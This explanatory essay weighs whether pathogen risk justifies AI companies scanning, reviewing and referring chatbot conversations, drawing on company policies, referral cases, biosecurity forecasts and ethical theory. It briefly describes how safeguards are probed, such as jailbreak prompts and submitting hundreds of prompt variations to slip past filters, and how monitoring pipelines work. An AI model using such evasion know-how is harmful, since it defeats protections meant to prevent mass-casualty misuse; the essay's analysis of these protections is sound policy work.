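# Whether catastrophic stakes justify reading individual AI conversations

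## What it means to read an AI conversation, and who does it now

Companies that run AI chatbots examine what people type into them. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, software searches conversations for signs of misuse, and employees read some of the ones it flags. Both companies also reserve the right to give conversations to the police without being asked. The most serious reason given for this practice is that a chatbot might help someone cause mass casualties, especially with a pathogen that could start an epidemic. The dispute over whether this risk justifies reading private conversations is partly about ethics and partly about whether reading them would work.

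Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily between hosts. The user may be a virologist, a student, a novelist or someone planning a mass killing, and any of them could type the same words. Someone has to decide whether software may examine the request, whether an employee may read the whole conversation, and whether the police should see it.

Anthropic disclosed a similar case in September 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported that the company's systems had blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The application proposed enhancing chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Enhancing a pathogen means changing it so that it spreads more easily, kills more often or escapes immunity. Scientists were behind the biological requests that Anthropic stopped, according to CBS News' *Anthropic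 says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Chikungunya disables far more often than it kills, so the case falls short of a catastrophe, but it shows how little a reader may learn from a request about the person who made it.

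### Five stages

"Reading a conversation" can mean several different acts. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) separates them using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, information always flows within a setting that has its own norms, and a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the information began. A full description of a flow names the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any of these creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. For example, a patient can appropriately tell her doctor about her drinking, but sending the same account to her employer would break the norms of the medical setting.

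For conversations with a chatbot, Cheon and colleagues arrive at five stages.

| Stage | Who or what receives the text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The AI model, run by a company that stores the text | Nothing yet: the text serves to produce a reply |
| Detection | The company's scanning software | The purpose shifts from answering the user to looking for risk |
| Review | The company's reviewers | A person reads the text and decides what to do about it |
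| Referral | The police or another authority | The text leaves the company, possibly with account details |
| Later use | Prosecutors and courts | The purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing it |

In detection, software scans a conversation for signs of misuse, and no person sees the text. If the software classifies the conversation as suspicious, it flags it. Human review begins when a person working for the company reads the conversation, usually because it was flagged. Referral means that the company gives the conversation to an authority that has not asked for it.

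In Florida, a woman's messages to Claude led to a criminal charge within five days. On 26 September 2026 she allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day wrote that she had a new gun. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the rest from the arrest report and court records. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, a human review team examined them because of their severity, and the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at her home. By 30 September she faced a felony charge under a Florida statute on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The sheriff said she later told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

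A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. A user might welcome software that blocks a dangerous reply but object to an employee reading the exchange. Another might want the police to check on a person who writes about a new gun, but think that typing the words to a machine should not itself be a crime. Cheon and colleagues, who propose eight criteria for a justified referral, argue that punishment needs a separate justification even when the referral was right. They add that some statutes on threats presuppose that the threat reached another person, or at least that another person could see it. Courts would have to decide whether text addressed only to an AI meets that condition.

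### Practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

The fullest public account of the routine is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which concerns violence. OpenAI scans what users write and how they behave. Its tools include classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained staff then assess what the tools flag, looking beyond the flagged message to the conversation around it and patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a signal of danger without establishing what the user meant.

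The reviewer may dismiss the flag, send the case up for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones, and the user can appeal. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation under "structured criteria", which OpenAI does not publish. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". After the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that a case can meet this standard even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

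OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a separate arrangement for biology. Monitors run at all times on every product that offers the company's most advanced models. If a reply looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, which people join "when needed". OpenAI may suspend the account, investigate the user further and, "in egregious cases", notify the police, though it does not define "egregious". This test differs from the one for violence. A person enhancing a virus could be months away from harming anyone, so the danger might be grave without being imminent.

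Anthropic's Safeguards Team does the monitoring. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows the company to warn a user it suspects of a violation, or to slow, limit or end the user's access.

Scanning software largely determines how long a conversation remains available to read. Anthropic tells consumers in *How long do you store my data?* that a conversation they delete disappears from their history immediately and from the company's back-end storage within 30 days. Users who let Anthropic train models on their chats agree to storage for up to five years, with identifying details removed. If the automated systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the software's classification scores for up to seven. The flag alone is enough, so an innocent conversation flagged by mistake can stay on file for two years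 even though no person ever judged it harmful.

Anthropic has been most specific about who may open a stored conversation when addressing certain business customers. These organisations had zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider discards prompts and replies once it has processed them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for anyone using its most capable models, a change that set off a dispute over business data. The company says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) that it requires storage because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may submit hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Software that examines each prompt separately without storing it would miss the pattern.

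By default, no employee can read these customers' stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic states these limits for organisations that previously had zero data retention. On the same page, it exempts consumer plans from the change and does not extend the promise about reviewers and logs to them.

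Anthropic's terms for referral are broad and cover far more than epidemics. Cheon and colleagues quote the privacy policy of 10 September 2026, under which the company may share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". Its consumer terms also allow it to report users to the police at its "sole discretion". A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), noted other grounds in the July version of the policy, including addressing fraud "or other illegal activity" and enforcing the company's own terms.

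Of the six American companies that Cheon and colleagues compared, OpenAI was the only one to state that people decide whether to refer a conversation, and the only one to limit referrals to imminent danger. But its general privacy policy still allows sharing with governments to protect the company's rights and property, and OpenAI has not said which document prevails. Anthropic seems to have been more careful in Florida than its published terms require, since people reviewed the messages first.

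An earlier referral shows how much of the process outsiders cannot see. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes a Claude user who claimed on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 to have bought a rifle, and who named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September he had not been charged. Brinsa complains that the company's policies cover what it may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold, though he does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. The delay of more than three days supports his complaint, because an outsider cannot tell whether the time was spent on detection, review or deliberation.

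### What American law allows

US law leaves most of these choices to the companies. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute on email and other stored messages, has an emergency exception that allows providers to disclose message contents to the government but does not require them to. The provider must believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A separate rule requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. Whether the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled, and Cheon and colleagues use its emergency exception only as a benchmark.

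Stricter conditions apply when the authorities request a conversation. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) asks American authorities for a warrant or its equivalent before it releases the content of conversations. It also promises to tell the user beforehand, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. OpenAI and Anthropic both make an exception for emergency requests, on much the same terms as the statute. When the police obtain a conversation with a warrant, a judge has approved the disclosure and the user will usually learn of it. If the company refers the conversation to the police itself, it alone makes the decision, and none of the six companies states that it informs the user afterwards.

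### Why pathogens dominate the argument

The referrals in Florida and San Francisco both concerned guns, but the argument for reading conversations rests mainly on pathogens. Unlike a gunman, a contagious pathogen can kill people far from the attacker, because each infected person can pass it on. One successful attack could kill millions, so even a slight chance of preventing it may seem to justify a large intrusion. In 2025, OpenAI said it was worried that AI might help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled people make weapons. The company noted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

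Preparation for such an attack may also look like research. A reviewer of the Florida messages had only to judge whether the writer meant an explicit threat, but a question about how a virus spreads contains no threat, and the answer is useful for designing vaccines as well as weapons. OpenAI deals with part of the problem without reading conversations, by training its models to give the general public an overview but not step-by-step instructions or help with failed laboratory work. The company therefore doesn't have to judge each user's motives, but legitimate scientists also get less help. It was developing fuller access for them through vetted institutions.

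Human review is supposed to supply the context that a single request lacks, so that a reviewer can infer what the user intends. The chikungunya case is a reason to be cautious about this. Anthropic blocked help with the biological requests without needing to know what the research was for, and it still could not tell after studying the requests closely enough to publish an account of them.

There are three main positions on the practice, and they differ on which of its stages are acceptable. The first is based on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On this view, the lives at stake outweigh the loss of privacy even when the chance of saving them is small, which favours scanning, human review and referral. The second is that people have a right not to have their private conversations read, however many lives are at stake, and that the company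 infringes this right by the time an employee opens the text, if not earlier. The third applies a test of proportionality, under which each intrusion must serve a legitimate aim, be suited to it, be necessary for it and do no more harm than good. A narrow scan for pathogen enhancement might pass this test, while general reading would fail it.

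## The expected-value case for reading

People who defend reading on grounds of expected value compare two totals: the harm they expect it to prevent, and the privacy and money they expect it to cost. "Reading" here covers scanning, human review and referral together. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A single attack with an engineered pathogen could kill millions of people.
2. AI models make such an attack more likely, because they help people who would otherwise lack the skill.
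3. Some of these people reveal what they are doing in conversation, so reading would stop a share of the attacks.
4. Lost privacy is a real cost, but a limited one that a decision-maker can weigh against lives.
5. Companies and governments should choose the policy with the best expected outcome.

It follows that reading is worth it if:

(fall in annual probability of catastrophe) × (loss if it happens) > (number of users) × (average privacy cost per user per year) + (annual running costs)

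Suppose that reading conversations lowers the annual chance of an epidemic that would kill two million people by one in 100,000. Reading then saves 20 lives a year on average. In almost every year it will save none, and nearly everyone whose conversation an employee opens will be innocent. A defender of reading can accept both facts, because preventing 20 expected deaths a year may still outweigh a very small loss to each user. But the users' losses also add up. If each of a billion users bears a loss worth ten cents a year, the total is $100 million a year.

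Both sides of the comparison are annual because the costs recur. Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, made this point about tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). Moving people away from the coast would save more lives than installing sirens, but in most places it would probably cost more than it was worth, because the yearly cost has to be compared with the yearly expected loss, not the whole loss from a single tsunami.

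The formula also depends on how much reading lowers the probability of a catastrophe, not on the probability itself. If reading never catches a plotter, it is worthless however likely an epidemic is. The main forecasts estimate the size of the danger but not how much reading would reduce it.

### How likely an epidemic is

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026.

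The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The institute ran the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. Most participants had not expected AI to reach it until after 2030.

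Taken at face value, these forecasts imply that AI has already added 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the added risk would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year.

A laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt the higher figure. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from summer 2025, a few of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group that also had AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

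The institute had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026) that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The virologists overestimated most, with medians of 30% and 40%.

The same people had put the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.3%. Their forecast covered a slightly broader event than the earlier panel's, because an outbreak also counted if it caused $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest left them unchanged. The median fell to 0.2%. Although AI had passed the virology test by then, the typical forecaster on this second panel put the risk far below 1.5%.

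The trial does not settle the matter, because AI models have improved since the summer of 2025. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They thought this unlikely to happen soon, predicting that 7% of novices would succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But the first panel had badly underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, and the second could be making the same mistake about laboratory work.

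The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Before the trial results came out, a quarter of the second panel put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If reading removed the same fraction of the risk in either case, it would be at least 200 times as valuable at the higher estimates as at the lower ones. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the results and one another's answers.

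Forecasts of still larger epidemics diverge too. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risks than specialists did. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the forecasts into yearly probabilities that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity. These range from 0.04% to 0.06% for superforecasters and from 0.05% to 0.35% for specialists, depending on the period.

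One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so even a probability of 0.05% means 40,000 expected deaths a year. These forecasts cover engineered pathogens from any source, with or without AI. They suggest that much of the expected loss may come from the rarest and worst outcomes, for which there is the least evidence. An argument that relies on such outcomes risks what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, where a large enough imagined loss, however improbable, justifies any demand.

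### The GovAI model

The formula also needs a figure for the loss. The most detailed attempt to supply one is Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI. Righetti considered only lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five who engineer a virus to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defined an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people.

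His model multiplies six quantities. Where the table gives three figures, they are, in order, for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

| Quantity | Baseline | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same |
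| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, including detection | 65%; 26%; 26% | Same |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same |

The right-hand column describes a hypothetical AI that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra 10% of the science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes no further safeguards are in place.

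On these assumptions, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1.0%, partly because the help makes less difference to the biologists who are most likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Righetti converts the extra 12,000 deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency uses about this figure. At that rate, 12,000 deaths come to roughly $100 billion a year.

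The attempt rate is one of the weakest inputs. Righetti based it partly on past cases, counting about two cases in 30 years in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic agent if one had been available. He also compared these attacks with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. Public records may miss most plots. They contain about one American case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told him the true number exceeded ten a year. His 90% ranges for the AI scenario are therefore wide, at 0.15% to about 13% a year and 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths.

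Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Valued in the same way, that increase comes to about $50 billion. But they had read Righetti's draft first, which may have drawn their answers towards his.

The headline figures also appear inconsistent. Dividing 12,000 extra deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in probability implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, well short of the 2.5 million in the table. This is probably because Righetti reports medians from many simulations, and a median is barely affected by the few runs with enormous death tolls. Expected value requires the mean. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same rise in probability would mean about 21,000 extra deaths a year, valued at $186 billion.

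The $100 billion figure could therefore be too low even on Righetti's own assumptions. It also leaves out larger groups, states, and a further scenario in which AI helps discover new viruses, where he puts the increase at about $440 billion. But the figure applies only once AI has passed his two tests. The novices in the Active Site trial, who faced different and shorter tasks, got no measurable benefit from AI.

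### What reading would have to achieve

Righetti's figure makes it possible to calculate a break-even price for privacy. If AI has added $100 billion a year in expected losses and a billion people use chatbots, the added risk is $100 per user per year. The value of reading conversations depends on how much of that risk it would remove.

| Share of the added risk removed | Expected deaths avoided per year | Value per year | Value per user per year |
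|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | $10 billion | $10 |
| 1% | 120 | $1 billion | $1 |
| 0.1% | 12 | $100 million | $0.10 |

The shares in the first column are illustrative and not drawn from any study. Reading passes the test if the average user's loss of privacy, plus that user's share of the running costs, is worth less than the amount in the last column. For example, a system that cost $500 million a year to run would cost 50 cents per user. Reading that removed only 0.1% of the added risk would then fail even if nobody minded losing privacy.

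The average loss can hide large differences between users, because employees read only a few of the conversations that software scans. Suppose that scanning alone does no harm and that employees read the conversations of one user in 1,000 each year. An average loss of $1 per user then allows a loss of $1,000 for each person whose conversations they read. A defender of reading would therefore want software to select the conversations first. But if people become more guarded because an employee *might* read what they write, that loss would fall on all billion users. Researchers would need to measure whether this happens.

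Other safeguards reduce what reading can add. The institute's first panel considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The experts then assumed that AI companies kept their models' internal parameters private, so that outsiders could not run altered copies, and guarded against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also assumed that the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With all three measures in place, the median forecast fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline.

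The experts thus expected these three measures, none of which requires an employee to read users' conversations, to remove almost 90% of the increase. If the measures were equally effective in Righetti's scenario, roughly $10 billion of added risk would remain. If reading conversations then removed a tenth of that risk, it would be worth about $1 per user instead of $10. The comparison is rough, because the two studies assume different capabilities and define an epidemic differently, but it shows that reading is worth less if a society adopts other safeguards first.

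The same correction applies inside an AI company. Human review deserves credit only for preventing attacks that scanning and blocking would have missed. When a model refuses to explain how to enhance a pathogen, the user doesn't get that help, whether or not anyone reads the exchange. A defender of human review can answer that a refused user can still try again or turn to another company's model, and that referral might stop them.

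### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the argument its most general form. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and eventually some people would have destroyed cities.

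According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks these few could plausibly number more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Punishment does not deter them, so the police would have to stop them while they were still preparing.

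Bostrom sketches a system that could do this, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and an officer reviews whatever the software flags as suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. AI companies follow the same sequence, although they see only what people type to a chatbot.

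He also argues that waiting for proof may be a mistake, because such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Governments might therefore build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. A defender of reading could respond to the Active Site trial in the same way, arguing that if companies wait for proof that AI helps novices, they may start too late.

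Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He calls his reasoning one consideration in favour of surveillance and does not judge the overall balance. "This paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance," he told the student newspaper Cherwell, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Mass surveillance could help a despotic government suppress rebellion or a majority impose its opinions, and lasting repression would itself be a catastrophe that the calculation should include.

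His argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, so it could cover mass killing but not every breach of a chatbot company's usage policy. He suggests starting with partial measures where the danger seems greatest, such as tracking biological materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, and requiring suppliers to know their customers. Scanning chatbot conversations for pathogen enhancement is closer to these measures than to the Panopticon.

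The dangers also differ in scale. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. The typical epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million. An attack would have to be several hundred times as deadly to reach Bostrom's death threshold, so his case for watching everyone does not apply directly to the risks that forecasters now attribute to chatbots.

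### Posner and the price of privacy

Posner had earlier applied cost-benefit analysis to civil liberties in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which examined asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He held that the method is useful even when the probabilities are little more than informed guesses, and that it shows that societies do too little about all four risks. The bookseller Powell's lists "a pragmatic attitude toward civil liberties" among the remedies he proposed. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner suggested that lawyers may be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much vigorous action against terrorism harms civil liberties. In the formula, they enter too high a figure for lost privacy and so reject measures that would otherwise pass.

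WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) reported that he was open to restricting what foreign students could study and to using torture to root out terrorists. The formula alone gives no reason to rule out torture, since a large enough expected loss will outweigh any finite harm. Someone can support using software to scan for pathogen enhancement and still reject torture, but they need a principle from outside the calculation to exclude any method altogether.

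Posner's critics also questioned how he did the weighing. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) was persuaded that each of the four risks deserved more effort, but thought Posner had developed his general framework thinly and applied it unevenly. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy complained that the analysis in a later book of his, on terrorism, always seemed to favour curtailing rights. It added that most civil libertarians are not absolutists and do weigh harms against benefits, but that they think the danger is smaller than Posner did and doubt that the measures achieve much. If that is right, many opponents of reading AI conversations could accept Posner's formula and dispute only the numbers put into it.

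Some critics object to the trade itself. Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, complained that Posner had a "statist solution" for each of the four catastrophes and answered terrorism by trading liberty for security. A more basic objection is that privacy has no price. On this view, a figure such as $1 per user makes the loss seem precisely known, when it differs from person to person and no market measures it.

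The usual reply is that any policy implies a price, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a company knew that reading would prevent 120 expected deaths a year, the middle row of the table above. Leaving running costs aside, it would in effect be valuing its billion users' privacy at $1 or more each if it chose not to read, and at less than $1 if it did. A company that looks for pathogen enhancement but ignores talk of shoplifting has likewise decided that only the first harm justifies the intrusion. A company that declines to name a figure still makes this choice, but makes it harder for anyone else to examine.

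This reply refutes the claim that a company can avoid trade-offs altogether. But it doesn't show how much users' privacy is worth, or that the company is entitled to make the trade for them. A woman who refuses $1,000 to reveal a friend's secret has, in the same sense, implied that the secret is worth more than $1,000. But she may have refused because the secret isn't hers to sell, in which case a higher offer wouldn't change her mind.

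## The case that reading violates a right

Some opponents of reading hold that a private conversation is like the friend's secret, and that the company has no right to trade it away. They have to explain what the user's right to privacy protects and why it should still hold when millions of lives may be at stake.

### A diary or a bank record

In *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), the American law professor Neil Richards started from freedom of thought and extended its protection to what people read and what they say in confidence. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), he divided the theory into two claims. The normative claim is that free citizens should be able to make up their own minds about ideas, and so need protection while they think, read and consult people they trust. The empirical claim is that people avoid ideas that others might find deviant when they think someone is watching.

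Richards does not think the empirical claim needs strict proof. American courts already distrust rules that might deter valuable speech, and they tolerate some harmful speech to avoid censorship. He wants them to be as wary of surveillance that affects reading and thinking. Bostrom also appealed to caution, but he used it to argue that governments might have to build surveillance before anyone had proved the danger. An appeal to caution can't settle the dispute, because Bostrom fears an error that would kill people, while Richards fears one that would reduce freedom of thought.

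The digital rights group EFF says tens of millions of people use chatbots to test ideas and ask questions they might never admit to another person. In *The state can read your mind*, the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones argues that such typing can be thinking, much as people work out what they believe in a notebook or an argument. Since the law treats freedom of thought as absolute, he concludes that the state should have no access to typing that is "genuinely exploratory and unfinished".

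His standard would be hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a user was exploring an idea or preparing to act on it without reading the text. It would also give a chatbot exchange more protection than a paper diary, which police can read if a judge allows it. Richards asks for less, saying the government should need at least a warrant supported by probable cause before it does "the digital equivalent of reading our diaries".

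American law used to give little privacy protection to information that people shared with companies. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had handed them over voluntarily and the bank's employees saw them in the ordinary course of business. The Court extended this "third-party doctrine" to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Chatbot users also send their words to a company whose employees may see them.

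The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) narrowed the doctrine further. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained location records from Google, which logged the position of users' phones about every two minutes. The majority considered how revealing the records were and whether users had really shared them. It called the records a "personal journal" that users consult for their own purposes, and compared them to emails and photographs, which people regard as their own even though Google stores them. Police therefore conduct a search when they obtain such records, and they generally need a warrant.

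A chatbot conversation is often more revealing than a location record, because it shows what a person wondered about and not just where she went. It is less clear whether the user has shared it. She addresses the company's product and wants a reply, while Google collected locations in the background. The ruling also restrains only the police, so although it strengthens the comparison with a diary, it gives users no legal right against OpenAI or Anthropic.

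In a New York case in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not cover 31 documents that a fraud defendant had produced with Claude, according to Practice Source's *Anything You Say to a Chatbot May Be Used Against You*. The ruling shows that a chatbot is not a lawyer, but it leaves open whether a chatbot is like a diary, because an ordinary diary has no such privilege either.

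Much of what people type to an AI, such as a request for a spreadsheet formula, is unlike a diary and has little to do with forming beliefs. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards, criticises intellectual privacy as too narrow and "politically fraught" to organise policy around. It recommends limiting technologies that make broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible. On this approach, the objection to searching a billion people's conversations does not depend on how many of those conversations contain serious thought.

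### The power of the reader

Richards also objects to the power that watchers gain over the person they watch, even if that person never learns of it. In the 1960s the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's home telephone and hid microphones in his hotel rooms, looking for private material that would discredit him. An honest official can acquire similar power by accident. If a search for terrorists turns up a minor offence, the official can choose whether to prosecute and use that choice as leverage.

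Richards argues that the same concern applies to companies, partly because governments can buy or subpoena the data they hold. A reviewer at an AI company gains this kind of power over a user, who cannot observe the reviewer in the same way. On this account, giving the reviewer access is itself part of the wrong, even if the reviewer behaves well.

### Rights as constraints

A company could accept all of this and still reply that saving lives matters more. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) explains how a right might withstand that reply. It distinguishes between treating respect for rights as a goal and treating rights as "side constraints". If the goal were to minimise violations of rights, a company could violate one person's rights whenever this prevented worse violations elsewhere. A side constraint limits what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of minimising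 violations. Nozick based this on Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. He argued that each person has only one life, and that there is no larger social being that is compensated when one person loses so that others can gain.

Suppose a virologist asks Claude how a virus spreads between hosts. She has threatened nobody. If an employee reads her conversation to make strangers safer, she loses privacy for their benefit, and the constraint forbids that however much they gain in total. The constraint does not protect someone who writes that she will shoot up a sheriff's office, because she has given grounds for suspicion. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the usual test for a warrant as a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. The Florida messages plausibly met that test, but a question that a student or novelist might also ask would not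 meet it on its own.

The constraint therefore permits some human review. But a company usually has to scan everyone's text with software before it has grounds to suspect anyone, so the position also depends on whether scanning alone invades privacy.

It is also debatable whether the reviewer uses the virologist as a means. A hostage-taker needs his hostage, but a reviewer has no use for an innocent conversation and would rather the software had never flagged it. The objection seems stronger if it rests on trespass, since the reviewer has entered something that belongs to the virologist, whether or not it was useful. Nozick similarly described rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Yet most people accept that airport staff may search the bags of passengers whom nobody suspects. A defender of the constraint has to explain why reading conversations is different, perhaps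 by arguing that a suitcase doesn't contain anyone's thoughts, or that passengers know about the search and agree to it.

### Whether small losses add up

Opponents of reading sometimes argue that each user may lose only a little privacy, but a billion small losses add up to a large one. This argument fits badly with a belief in rights, because many philosophers who reject sacrificing one person for a larger total also reject adding up small harms.

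The best-known example is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject, and that each individual may object only on their own behalf. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between curing Ann of a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Under Scanlon's view, no number of headaches outweighs Ann's life, because no one with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers. If the headaches were added together, a large enough number would outweigh her life.

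Suppose that reading a million innocent people's conversations would certainly save one life. If each person suffers only brief embarrassment, none has as strong a complaint as the person who would otherwise die. So a theory designed to stop the combined interests of many from outweighing an individual's favours reading in this case.

Alex Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation lets many weaker claims together outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is close enough to it in strength. A claim is close enough if a person could permissibly put it before a stranger's stronger claim. For example, someone may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

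Most losses of privacy probably fail this test. A man who let a stranger die rather than show a reviewer his questions about a rash would have behaved badly. But a user who risked wrongful arrest, or being exposed as gay to a hostile government, might be entitled to refuse. On Voorhoeve's view, then, an opponent of reading has to show that some losses are grave, not just that there are many.

Someone who believes in constraints can object that the virologist's claim to be left alone by the company differs in kind from the possible victim's claim to be helped. This objection has some force, but less when the intrusion is slight and the rescue is certain. For example, most people would allow a lost hiker to break into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death.

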